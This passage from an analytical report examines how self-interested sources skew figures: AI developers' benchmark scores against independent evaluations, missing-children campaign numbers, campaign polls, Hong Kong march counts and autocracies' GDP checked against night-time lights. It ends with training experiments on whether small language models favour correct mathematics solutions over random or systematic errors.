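### A larger gap across 194 pairs

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) reports a much bigger difference, with developers' scores averaging 5.0 points higher than those of independent evaluators (95 percent interval 3.51 to 6.55). The project is the work of one fellow, Sam Donahue, at SPAR, a fellowship programme for AI safety research. He assembled 194 pairs of scores in which a developer and an independent evaluator had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

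The project's website is inconsistent about the size of the gap. Its methodology page, SPAR's *How We Built This*, uses the model MiMo-V2-Flash as an example. The model's developer reported a score of 83.7 percent on GPQA Diamond, and the evaluator Artificial Analysis reported 83.5 percent. The caption calls this 0.2-point difference typical of the overall mean, but the mean is 5.0 points. Donahue (2026) also gives 5.0 in *About This Project*, so the caption is probably the mistake.

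It could also be a loose description of a skewed distribution. The width of the interval implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so a minority of very large gaps could produce a mean of 5 even if most gaps were close to zero. The median would show whether this is the case, but the project's summaries give only the mean. The summaries are also inconsistent on smaller points. The p-value for the comparison between countries is 0.29 in one place and 0.13 in another, and the number of benchmarks is given as either 291 or 350, perhaps because the text uses different versions of the data.

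Donahue took the scores from three databases, which often use different names for the same model. A language model grouped the names and assigned a confidence level to each match. If the level was below 0.85, the model repeated the task three times, and the match was accepted only if all three attempts agreed. The software then checked whether the two scores in a pair came from the same model version, benchmark version and test method.

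The check on test methods is the weakest, because a language model has to judge whether the methods match when the sources don't describe them, and developers seldom describe theirs. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) looked at 180 combinations of model and benchmark with scores from both a developer and an outside evaluator. The developers' records included none of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the maximum length of an answer, while the outside evaluators' records included 17 percent of them on average.

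Some of the 194 pairs therefore probably compare a developer's best setup with an evaluator's ordinary one. SPAR reports that an audit of the project found 27 methodological problems. One was that the choice of model variants favoured reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The pairs also cover only about 15 benchmarks, and the same developers recur, so the interval is too narrow if it treats the pairs as independent.

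The estimates of 1.1 and 5.0 points could both be right. GPQA Diamond has four possible answers per question, so a developer has few choices to make about how to run it, while other benchmarks allow many more.

### Errors in the reference

An evaluator with no stake in a model's score can still make errors that push the score in one direction. In an experiment described in its newsletter, Epoch AI ran open models, whose weights anyone can download, through different hosting companies. Some companies returned empty or cut-off answers, and others rejected requests because of traffic limits. These faults lower a score, so they create a positive gap even if the developer's figure is correct. Hosting companies also served a new model noticeably worse than established ones, which matters because evaluators want to test new models quickly. Epoch AI says it normally fixes such errors before publishing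 a score, but other evaluators may be less careful.

Another habit narrows the gap between evaluators' scores and developers' scores. To check that a hosted model works properly, evaluators try to reproduce a known score, often the developer's. If they look for faults while their score is too low and stop once it matches, they will agree with the developer partly because of how they searched.

The evaluator's effort affects scores most for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compares 66 published scores with results from the researchers' own harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and instructions. The researchers reproduced 44 scores within the margin of error, exceeded 17 and fell short of 5. Four of those five were on a coding benchmark whose public test environments leak later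 changes to the code, which may include the solution. The overall results are evidence against widespread inflation of published scores, but the researchers benefit from showing that their harness performs well, so their results aren't neutral either.

### How honest choices raise a score

A benchmark score depends on the model and on the prompt, software and amount of computation used in the test. A developer can report the score accurately and still lead customers whose setup differs to expect too much.

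Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes how a prompt widened the reported lead of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024. On MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, reported a score of 88.7 percent, and compared it with rivals' scores obtained without such a prompt. With the method used for the rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2 percent, which reduces its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI disclosed the prompt in a caption but did not make clear that the other models were tested without it.

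The harness can matter far more. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and measured 62.7 percent with its own harness and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). The independent test thus confirmed OpenAI's headline figure and also produced one 37 points lower. Neither figure is wrong, but a customer needs to know which setup they will be using.

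Scores also depend on the inference engine, the program that runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only the engine, keeping the model, its settings and the hardware the same, and scores moved by up to 16.6 points. Yet researchers rarely name the engine in their publications.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an extreme case of how the treatment of unreadable answers can change a score. The model Gemma-4 answered 1,000 questions on a cybersecurity benchmark, but the scoring program could read only two of its answers, both of them correct. The benchmark's released rule ignores unreadable answers, which gives Gemma-4 a score of 100 percent. Its score would be 0.2 percent if unreadable answers counted as wrong.

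Developers also choose how much computing to use when they test a model. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removing the limits on memory and working time raised agents' scores by roughly 5 to 10 percent. A developer can afford more computing than most customers, and it has more reason than an outside evaluator to keep trying different setups on its own model. If it reports the best result, the score will be biased in its favour even though it has measured everything correctly.

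A developer can also benefit when a rival's score is too low. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with scores that OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023, although GPT-4 Turbo was already available and outscored Opus on more than half of their shared benchmarks. Chan considers Anthropic's choice reasonable but notes that many readers drew the wrong conclusion from it. Rerunning the rival models under one setup would avoid the problem, but Türkoğlu (2026) found in *The novelty exposed* that only 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models did this.

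### Prompts that help and prompts that hurt

The effect of prompts is easiest to study in embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find similar texts. Many of these models take a prompt, a short instruction describing the task. MTEB, a widely used set of benchmarks, scores each model with a single prompt per task, which the developer can supply.

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, ran six small models on 11 English-language tasks, with about 40 sensible prompts for each task, and checked where the published scores fell among the results. For most models, the published score was above the median, and Qwen3's score on one search task was near the top of the range. The researchers compare this pattern to p-hacking and stress that it can happen without bad intent, since a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best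 during development.

Some published scores were much too low. On three tasks, the BGE models' scores were at or below the bottom of the range. Their default prompt was "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages", and MTEB used it even for tasks such as classifying the sentiment of tweets. A developer trying to inflate its scores would have replaced that prompt, so these errors look more like neglect.

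A score above the median isn't always an overstatement. Customers who use a prompt the developer recommends should get roughly the published performance. The median is a fairer guide for customers who write their own prompts.

Prompt choice can also change a model's rank, though a developer who controls only its own model's prompts seems to have limited power to do this. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen report that the model bge-large rises from fifth place to third when it gets its best prompts and the other models keep their defaults. But when they resampled the tasks and prompts to allow for chance, its average rank improved only from 4.1 to 3.9. Every model could reach first place or come close if it had its best prompts and its rivals had their worst. This would require control over every model's prompts, which a company has when it runs all the tests for its own announcement.

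### A launch announcement that kept changing

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and restored it later that afternoon with several benchmark figures changed. The company said it could not disclose why it had withdrawn the page, but that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmarks. By the following evening it had changed some figures again. Forlini (2026) traced the changes through archived copies of the announcement in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

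| Figure | First version | Revised | Revised again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, mathematics | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mathematics | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cybersecurity | 5.5% | 11.5% | – |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | – |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1, health | 56.6% | 58.1% | – |
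| Anthropic's Opus 5, health | 54.5% | 56.4% | – |

Two of the first revisions strongly favoured OpenAI: one halved Astra's hallucination rate, and the other took almost 10 points off a rival's mathematics score. OpenAI later reversed all of the change to the hallucination rate and about half of the change to the mathematics score. The changes to the health scores went against OpenAI because they improved the results of two Anthropic models.

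It is unclear whether OpenAI benefits more from a high or a low score for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous model, because a high score reflects well on the company but makes Astra look like a smaller advance. Eight figures from a single launch, some of them since reversed, are too few to show a one-directional bias.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. It said it had made the corrections to make the figures its best estimate of how the available model performs. The cybersecurity figure fits that account, since OpenAI said the 11.5 percent came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. It also said it was considering a return to 5.5. In the announcement, OpenAI stated that each score was the maximum at any level of effort, so it was openly reporting best results rather than typical ones.

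Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common before a launch but companies should say what changed in the test. Such details would help readers interpret the fall in the hallucination rate from 4.2 to 2.0 percent. The fall is within the few points of noise that OpenAI described, but it cuts the rate by about half. Whether chance could explain the fall depends on the number of questions in the test, which OpenAI's technical documentation does not give, as the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out.

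### Publishing the best of 27 variants

Developers can influence which results appear on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, even though they don't run its tests. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model, with more credit for beating strong opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested several unreleased variants at once and made only their preferred one public. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

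This creates a bias even if every vote is honest. Each variant's score is its true strength plus random noise, because the number of votes is limited. Suppose the variants are equally strong and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. The better of two scores will exceed the true value by 0.56σ on average, the best of 10 by about 1.5σ and the best of 27 by about 2σ. The errors cancel out across the full set of scores, but the developer publishes only one of the highest.

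Singh and colleagues tried this on the leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference is noise, because the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. That is true, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have gained from the noise.

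The disagreement over the size of the advantage is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena puts it at around 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, objects that the simulated variants differed in true quality and that the result depends on how much they differed. If a developer uses the votes to find a variant that is better, that variant's higher score is accurate. Only the part of a gain due to luck is bias, and this part shrinks as votes accumulate.

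The note's distinction is correct, and it makes the larger estimates a poor guide to bias. The smaller bias also fades on the leaderboard, because new visitors keep voting after the release. It may last longer elsewhere, since articles written on launch day keep the first score. Arena used to announce scores after 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. In its reply, Arena said it planned to label a score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, if more than 10 models had been privately tested together.

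Both sides have a stake in the answer. Several of the critics work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard and believed Arena showed its models too rarely, and Arena was defending its own product. Like the French unions and police, the two sides have opposed interests, but the midpoint of 11 and 100 would mean little because the figures measure different things.

Private testing also gives developers data about what voters like. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar questions, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters. But if such training does raise a score, an outside evaluator who repeats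 the benchmark will get the same high score. Repeating the benchmark can confirm that the developer reported its score correctly, but not that the model is equally good at anything else.

In 2025 Meta denied that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version of the model. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. Llama 4 Maverick has the largest gap in the GPQA table above, at 2.8 points, though nothing links that gap to the disputed results.

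### Which scores developers show

Developers also choose which benchmarks to mention. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 percent were used by only one developer, and 38.5 percent appeared in only one release.

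This variety would make it easy to hide poor results, as drug companies once could by leaving failed trials unpublished. Chan observes that the GPT-4o announcement covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and wonders whether GPT-4o did worse than Opus on the others. The counts don't prove that developers select favourable results, because new or specialised benchmarks have few users anyway. Outsiders can't tell how many scores a developer left out, because benchmark runs have no register like the FDA's files.

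Scores from different sources can seldom be compared. In a collection of more than 100,000 results, Reuel and colleagues found only one source for 98.2 percent of the combinations of model and benchmark. That source was usually an outside evaluator, but for benchmarks that test agents, developers were the only source in 15.1 percent of cases. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The researchers considered only the size of these differences, so the figure doesn't show whether developers' scores were higher.

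None of these studies tested whether language models repeat developers' scores as fact. When a developer is the only source for a score, a model has no other figure to repeat.

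## Advocacy figures, campaign polls and government growth statistics

Researchers and journalists have looked for bias in advocacy figures, campaign polls and government growth statistics by comparing them with national surveys, election results, independent crowd counts and satellite images. They need these other sources because, unlike a benchmark test, a protest march or a year of economic growth can't be repeated to check the reported number.

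### A number for one crime and stories about another

In the early 1980s, campaigners in the United States told the public that strangers abducted 50,000 children a year. Other claims cited 40,000 children who were never found, 500 murders and 5,000 unidentified bodies. Large numbers drew attention to the cause, so the campaigners' interest direction was +1. Records from the FBI, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and other organizations support none of these claims.

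In *Rhetoric in Claims-Making*, the sociologist Joel Best (1987) analysed the campaign as persuasion and found that its claims rested on a broad definition of the problem, horrific examples and large estimates. The combination misleads even if each part is defensible, because the broad definition yields a large number, the examples come from the rarest and worst cases, and a listener assumes that the number counts cases like the examples.

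The US Justice Department later measured how much the definition matters. Legally, holding someone for a modest time or moving them a short distance can count as abduction, and this often happens during another crime. The Office of Justice Programs, the department's research and grants arm, explains that its second national study of missing children used two definitions because the legal one alone would not show the risk of the kidnappings people had in mind, which the study called "stereotypical kidnappings". *Child Victims of Stereotypical Kidnappings Known to Law Enforcement in 2011* (2016), a bulletin from the department's juvenile justice office (OJJDP), specifies that the kidnapper must be a stranger or slight acquaintance who moves the child at least 20 feet or holds the child for at least an hour. The kidnapper must also do at least one of the following: keep the child overnight,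 travel at least 50 miles, demand a ransom, intend to keep the child, or kill the child.

*Nonfamily Abducted Children*, which presents the second study's results from the late 1990s, estimates that people outside the family abducted 58,200 children during the study period. Only 115 of these were stereotypical kidnappings. The campaigners' figure of 50,000 was 14 percent below the estimate for all nonfamily abductions, but more than 400 times the number of stereotypical kidnappings.

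A count near 58,200 is possible without invented cases if the definition is wide enough to include brief confinement during an assault. But the near match doesn't mean that the campaigners had counted well. They had no such survey, and they spoke of strangers, while the legal category includes abductors whom the child knew. No choice of definition would make the claim about murders correct. Kidnappers killed the child in 40 percent of the stereotypical cases, or about 46 children, not 500.

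The decade or more between the claim and the survey probably doesn't explain the gap. The Office of Justice Programs' *Number of Child Kidnappings by Strangers Unchanged* (2016) reports that the number of these kidnappings stayed about the same over the next decade and a half, while a smaller share ended in the child's death.

The narrow definition also has problems. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that one of the "stereotypical" cases involved a 16-year-old who ran away to live with an adult boyfriend. He counted as a slight acquaintance because she had been seeing him for only a few months. A police force that wanted to look successful would also prefer 115 to 58,200, so neither number is neutral. To detect the bias, a reader has to check whether the publisher's examples and number come from the same category.

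The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children eventually cut its estimate to between 4,000 and 20,000 a year, but people kept quoting 50,000.

### Polls that campaigns release

Election polls can be checked against the vote, whereas the missing-children campaign had no such reference for its figures. Candidates pay for private polls throughout a race and publish only some of them. Hot Air's *When internal polls mislead, a whole campaign may be to blame* (2012), a repost of an earlier analysis, describes the usual explanation for these polls' errors, which is that campaigns release the ones with good news, so the public sees the outliers. It argues that this explanation is too generous to campaigns. Pollsters also decide who is likely to vote, how to word the questions, whether to include minor candidates and how hard to press undecided voters, and each decision can tilt a poll's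 result.

Selective publication alone can create a fairly large bias. In a close race between two candidates, an honest poll of 500 voters measures the lead with a standard error of about 4.5 points. A campaign that runs five such polls and publishes only the best will overstate its lead by about 5 points on average.

The Democratic primaries of August 2026 produced much larger misses. In Michigan's Senate primary, surveys affiliated with Abdul El-Sayed's campaign gave him a double-digit lead over Haley Stevens. He won by one point, according to Washington Monthly (2026), so those surveys overstated his lead by at least 9 points. That is about two standard errors of the lead in a poll of 500 people. A campaign would have to run about 27 unbiased polls and publish only the best one to produce an error that large by selection alone, and more than one survey showed a double-digit lead. The pollsters'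 assumptions about who would vote probably mattered more than selection.

The polls also affected how people saw the race. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that after Stevens voted on primary day, reporters' first question was how her opponent had built such a large lead.

A 9-point miss in the sponsor's favour is weaker evidence of sponsor bias than it seems, because several independent polls late in the campaign showed much the same lead. The sponsor's share of the error is the campaign poll's error minus the error of independent polls taken at the same time. In Michigan that difference was small by the end. Either the sponsor added little bias, or the independent pollsters had let the campaign's figures influence their own choices. We can't tell which from the election result.

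Independent polls did even worse in Wisconsin a week later. A second article in Washington Monthly (2026) says that the last two independent polls of the Democratic primary for governor had Francesca Hong winning by more than 20 points. The Washington Examiner's *Are pollsters compromised by socialists or just incompetent?* reports that David Crowley beat her by less than one point. Opinion may have moved late, since the former front-runner had left the race and Crowley had withdrawn and returned. Because the independent polls underestimated Crowley, any lean in his favour would have brought the poll his campaign published shortly before the vote closer to the result.

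These most recent American cases show how large a miss can be. They can't be used to estimate the average lean of campaign polls, because they are races that made news when the polls failed. Estimating the average would require comparing every campaign poll from an election year, including the accurate ones, with the result and with independent polls of the same race.

Rival campaigns have opposite interests, so a reader could take the midpoint of their polls, but sometimes only one campaign publishes. Washington Monthly notes that in Wisconsin and in Minnesota's Senate primary, one candidate released a poll while the main rival released none. A single poll gives the reader no midpoint to take, although the rival's silence hints that it had no favorable results to show.

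Sponsors sometimes publish results that look bad for them. Roll Call's *What can we learn from House Republican polling?* (2026) mentions a Republican-sponsored poll in which the Arizona congressman Juan Ciscomani trailed his Democratic opponent. A result against the sponsor's interest usually deserves more trust than one in its favour. But a party can also gain from looking vulnerable, for instance when it wants donors to worry about a seat, and in that case d would be −1. Roll Call advises readers to consider the data such releases leave out.

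### What a model of house effects has to assume

A pollster's consistent lean is called a house effect, whether or not a sponsor causes it. Statisticians estimate house effects with models like the one Jackman used in Australia, but the polls alone can't separate true support from a lean that all the pollsters share. To separate them, the analyst can assume that house effects average zero across all pollsters or across a trusted group. The other option is to set true support on election day equal to the actual result.

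Suppose a candidate really leads by 1 point. Four pollsters tied to the campaign overstate the lead by 10 points each, and two others are independent. Ignoring sampling noise, the estimated lead depends heavily on the assumption:

| Assumption | Estimate if the independent polls are accurate | Estimate if they are 9 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| All six house effects average zero | 7.7 | 10.7 |
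| The two independent house effects average zero | 1 | 10 |
| Support on election day equals the result | 1 | 1 |

With the first assumption, a campaign can move the estimate just by releasing more polls. When the independent polls are accurate, the model estimates that they lean 6.7 points against the candidate. The second assumption solves that problem but fails if the independent pollsters are wrong too, as they were in Michigan. Only the election result gives the right answer in both columns, but voters don't have it when they vote.

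An analyst can carry house effects over from the previous election if each pollster's lean has stayed the same. That assumption is hard to defend for pollsters who work for campaigns, because their d changes with the client. Primaries are harder still because the candidates are new and the electorate is difficult to predict. In the Columbia University model described earlier, leans are expected to be under 2 points, so a 9-point lean would be nearly impossible.

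### Three counts of a Hong Kong march

A march has no official result against which to check crowd estimates. Democracy campaigners marched through Hong Kong each 1 July, the anniversary of its return to China, and the organisers and police published very different counts. In 2019, anger over a bill to allow extradition to China swelled the crowd. Reuters' *Mass movement* (2019) gives counts of 550,000 from the organisers, 190,000 from the police and 265,000 from the Hong Kong Public Opinion Research Institute.

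The independent count came from Hong Kong University professor Paul Yip, geography researcher Edwin Chow and Raymond Wong's company C&R Wise AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *How AI helps count accurate crowd numbers in Hong Kong protests*. Malaysiakini explains that researchers can estimate the size of a rally in one place by multiplying the crowd's density by the area it fills. For a march, they do better to measure how many people pass a point in a short period and multiply that rate by the length of the event. Teams had counted by hand for more than a decade. Slashdot's *How AI Helped Improve Crowd Counting in Hong Kong Protests*, which quotes a New York Times report, reports that the 2019 team combined manual counts with software that tries to count every person.

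The midpoint of the organisers' and police figures is 370,000, about 40 percent above the independent count. If that count is right, the organisers overstated turnout by 285,000 and the police understated it by 75,000, so their biases are far from equal.

The police may have counted something other than total turnout, so their figure may not be an understatement. In 2014 they gave only the number of marchers at the peak, Ng and Ng reported in the South China Morning Post. The peak is lower than the total because people join a march late and leave early. If marchers set off at a steady rate over six hours and each spends two hours on the route, at most a third of them are there at once. A march of 300,000 would then peak at 100,000, and both figures would be correct.

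Figures from three years show how much the comparison can vary:

| March | Organisers | Police | Independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 530,000 | 200,000 | 105,000 to 200,000 |
| 2014 | 510,000 | 98,600 (peak) | 122,000 to 172,000 |
| 2019 | 550,000 | 190,000 | 265,000 |

The newspaper's method gave 140,408 for 2014, so the police peak was about 70 percent of that total. In 2019 the police figure was 72 percent of the independent one. The similarity suggests that the 2019 police figure may also have been a peak, in which case it could have been accurate. This is weak evidence, because using the academics' range for 2014 instead of the newspaper's figure gives a ratio anywhere from 57 to 81 percent.

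In 2004 the true turnout may have been below both sides' figures. *The Hong Kong 7/1 March* (2005), a collection of translated press reports, includes an estimate of 105,000 to 120,000 by John Bacon-Shone of Hong Kong University, who analysed photographs taken from a footbridge. If he was right, the midpoint of the two sides' figures, 365,000, was at least three times too high, and the police overcounted against their own side's interest, as they apparently did in Paris in January 2023. But a count at one bridge misses everyone who leaves before it or joins after it. The same collection gives Yip's own estimate for the march as 165,000 in one place and 200,000 in another, which is close to the police figure.

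The organisers' totals barely changed between 2014 and 2019, although the independent estimates imply that the crowd grew by at least half. In 2014 the organisers averaged the counts of three volunteer teams, which Yip dismissed as "almost impossible". Their total that year exceeded the newspaper's count by about 370,000. Subtracting that difference from their 2019 total leaves 180,000, well below the independent estimate of 265,000, so the bias measured at one march was no guide to the bias at the other.

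### Growth figures against night-time lights

Governments report their own economic growth, and almost all of them benefit from a high figure. No outside body can count a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces, from scratch. But satellites record how brightly each country shines at night. Countries use more light as their economies grow, and overstating GDP doesn't change how much light the satellites record. The same instruments observe every country, whatever its government.

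The economist Luis Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used these images to study how far autocracies exaggerate. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, a summary from the University of Chicago, describes the data: average brightness in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, GDP figures from the World Bank and a yearly freedom rating from the American organisation Freedom House. In simplified form, the regression is:

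log GDP = country constant + year constant + b × autocracy + (a + c × autocracy) × log lights + noise

The country constant absorbs lasting differences between countries, such as low use of street lighting in a rich country. The year constant absorbs changes that affect all countries at once, such as a new satellite. The elasticity in a full democracy is a, the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light rises by 1 percent. The number c is how much the elasticity grows as a country becomes more autocratic. If c is zero, the same percentage increase in light corresponds to the same percentage increase in reported GDP in every country.

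Martinez found that c is positive. Suppose that 10 percent more light goes with 3 percent more reported GDP in a democracy and 4.05 percent more in an autocracy. If light and real output are related in the same way in both, the autocracy has overstated its growth by about 35 percent, which is Martinez's main estimate. At that rate, true growth of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent. After 20 years, the economy would be 49 percent larger, but the official figures would show growth of 70 percent.

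A constant multiplier can only be a rough summary, because it would turn a 2 percent recession into a reported 2.7 percent one, which no government would want. An earlier draft, Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), finds a stronger effect in years of low growth. The April 2018 version also gave a lower multiplier, between 1.15 and 1.3, so the direction of the effect changed less across the revisions than its size.

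The estimate compares autocracies with democracies, so it would not include any exaggeration common to both. If democracies overstated their growth by 10 percent, the same ratio of 1.35 would mean that autocracies overstated theirs by nearly 50 percent.

Differences between economies could also explain why autocracies report more growth for the same increase in light. If their growth came from industries that produce a lot of value with little light, the gap would appear even with honest statistics. Martinez addresses this in two ways. He adjusts for many differences between countries, including economic structure, urbanisation and electrification, and the gap remains. He also looks at times when the incentive to misreport changes, and finds that the gap is wider before elections and after a country becomes ineligible for foreign aid. A government that needs to look poor to qualify for aid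 has a reason to keep reported income down, and it loses that reason when it loses eligibility. The economy's use of light has no obvious reason to change at the same time. The evidence from elections is weaker, because a government may really spend more before a vote, partly on items such as salaries that produce little light.

The satellite data are another weakness. *Lost in Translation?*, a 2025 review of how economists use night lights, criticizes their slow move from the older satellite series, which Martinez used, to a newer and more accurate one. The older images are coarse, but this matters most in studies of small areas, and Martinez compared whole countries. Random error in the lights would also tend to shrink the estimated elasticity everywhere, so it could create a false gap between democracies and autocracies only if the satellites measured changes less accurately in democracies.

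Studies with newer images have mixed results. In *Governments manipulate official Statistics*, Briviba, Frey and colleagues (2024) predicted GDP from the lights in these images for 195 countries from 2013 to 2019, and treated the gap between each prediction and the official figure as a sign of manipulation. They state in the abstract that democracy reduces manipulation, but in the introduction they report no association between manipulation and political rights, press freedom or the independence of the statistics office. They warn against reading their results as causal. The method also shares a problem with the house-effect models. The gaps in an ordinary regression average zero by construction, so some countries will appear to underreport even if every government exaggerates.

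Prabakaran and Ashyrov (2026), in *Remote sensing the lie*, combined older and newer satellite images of night-time lights in post-Communist countries from 1996 to 2020. Reported GDP was higher than the lights implied mainly in countries outside the European Union, with little sign of a gap in member states. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the control of corruption was associated with a 32 percent smaller gap. Corruption also drives firms to hide output from the authorities. Because hidden output still uses light, this should make official GDP look too low, yet the overstatement appears despite this effect. Prabakaran and Ashyrov do not claim that every discrepancy is deliberate.

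China is the most important exception. Clark, Dawson and colleagues (2017), in *Chinese Economic Growth Doesn't Appear Overstated*, estimated that growth since 2012 had never been appreciably lower than the official rate and in many years had been higher. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, also found no sign of the sharp contraction that some observers suspected in late 2015. Their benchmark combines various Chinese economic indicators, which they weighted using satellite data on night lights. An indicator that officials inflated by a steady amount could still move in step with the lights and get a large weight. Local figures are less reassuring. Briviba and colleagues cite a night-lights study which found that Chinese county officials were more likely to inflate GDP when they had a chance of promotion.

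Applying Martinez's 35 percent average to China would cut a reported growth rate of 7 percent to 5.2 percent, but the country-level studies suggest that this would make the figure less accurate. The average describes autocracies as a group and doesn't show which of them exaggerate.

### Whether chatbots repeat contested figures

No one appears to have published a test that scores chatbots' answers about contested advocacy figures like these against a reference, so it is unclear whether models repeat the campaigners' numbers, the critics' numbers or both.

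The missing-children claim would be a poor choice for such a test. Journalists and scholars have criticised it for four decades, so the correction probably appears many times in a model's training data, and a good answer would reveal little about how the model handles figures that nobody has corrected. A local march with an organisers' count, a police count and a little-known independent count would be more informative. The test would need many such marches, and would need to record how far each answer was too high or too low, because a single wrong answer could be noise.

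The scoring would also have to account for definitions. If a parent asked about kidnapping by strangers and a chatbot answered "58,200", it would be quoting a government survey correctly, but the parent would overestimate the danger by a factor of about 500.

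## Training experiments with random and consistent errors

Researchers who write a model's training text know every error in it, whereas nobody knows every error in the text used to train a commercial chatbot. They can therefore test whether a model trained on contradictory text filters out the errors, and whether the pattern of the errors matters. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, did this in more than 500 training runs, mostly using small language models and text that contains both correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

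### A score that frequency copying cannot raise

The main training text covers 5,000 problems, such as expanding brackets or solving equations. Each appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors are random. One wrong solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15, and the next might contain an unrelated slip. In another version, every error of a given type follows the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. In both versions, half of the solutions are wrong, so frequency alone does not favour the correct ones.

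After training, Krestnikov gave each model a problem and measured how much probability it assigned to each possible solution. His score is the correct solution's share of the total:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong solution]

The sum includes every wrong solution that his error-making program could have written for that problem, whether or not it appeared in the text.

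A model that only copied the training frequencies would score 50 percent. Suppose half of all training solutions are correct, and a problem has five equally likely wrong answers. The model can't tell which of the five errors to expect, so it gives a probability of 50 percent to the correct answer and 10 percent to each wrong one. A higher score means that training has favoured correct answers beyond their frequency in the data.

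The usual test compares the correct answer with a single wrong one, and the frequency copier does very well on it. In the example, the correct answer beats each error by 50 to 10, so the model appears to prefer the truth in every pair, even though the five errors together are as common as the correct answer. The more forms an error can take, the more the test overstates the model's preference for the truth. With a single false rule, each problem has only one wrong answer, so this distortion disappears.

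### Results up to 86 million parameters

In the model with 86 million parameters, or weights, the correct solution's share was 59.0 percent against random errors, 9 points above the copying level. Against the one error that the text contained, its share was 77.6 percent, and it was the more probable of the two in 87.4 percent of pairs. Comparing the last two figures with 50 percent would overestimate the effect three- or fourfold.

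Krestnikov repeated the experiment with a text in which each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a wrong solution:

| Parameters | Random errors, each problem solved both ways | Random errors, each problem solved once | One false rule, each problem solved once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
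| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

The two texts agree about random errors only at the largest size. A model that can't do the algebra spreads its probability over wrong answers, so the smaller models' very low scores don't show that they favour errors. In a related experiment, Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model on correct solutions only. It scored 64.1 percent when it should have scored 100. An 86-million-parameter model trained the same way scored 99.7 percent, so the 59.0 percent at that size is much more trustworthy.

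The models showed no preference for the truth at any size when the errors followed one false rule. When each problem appeared with both the correct and the false solution, the models favored the correct one between 43.5 and 48.8 percent of the time. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 percent to length, because the false rule produces slightly shorter solutions and models tend to assign shorter strings higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7 to 49.3 percent.

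The models also wrote their own solutions. At 86 million parameters, those trained on random errors solved 52.8 percent of problems, while those trained on a false rule solved 35.5 percent. Part of that gap could arise without any preference for the truth. A model that writes its most probable answer can solve a problem while giving the correct solution only 30 percent probability, if the other 70 percent is spread over many errors.

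### Errors that a model can predict

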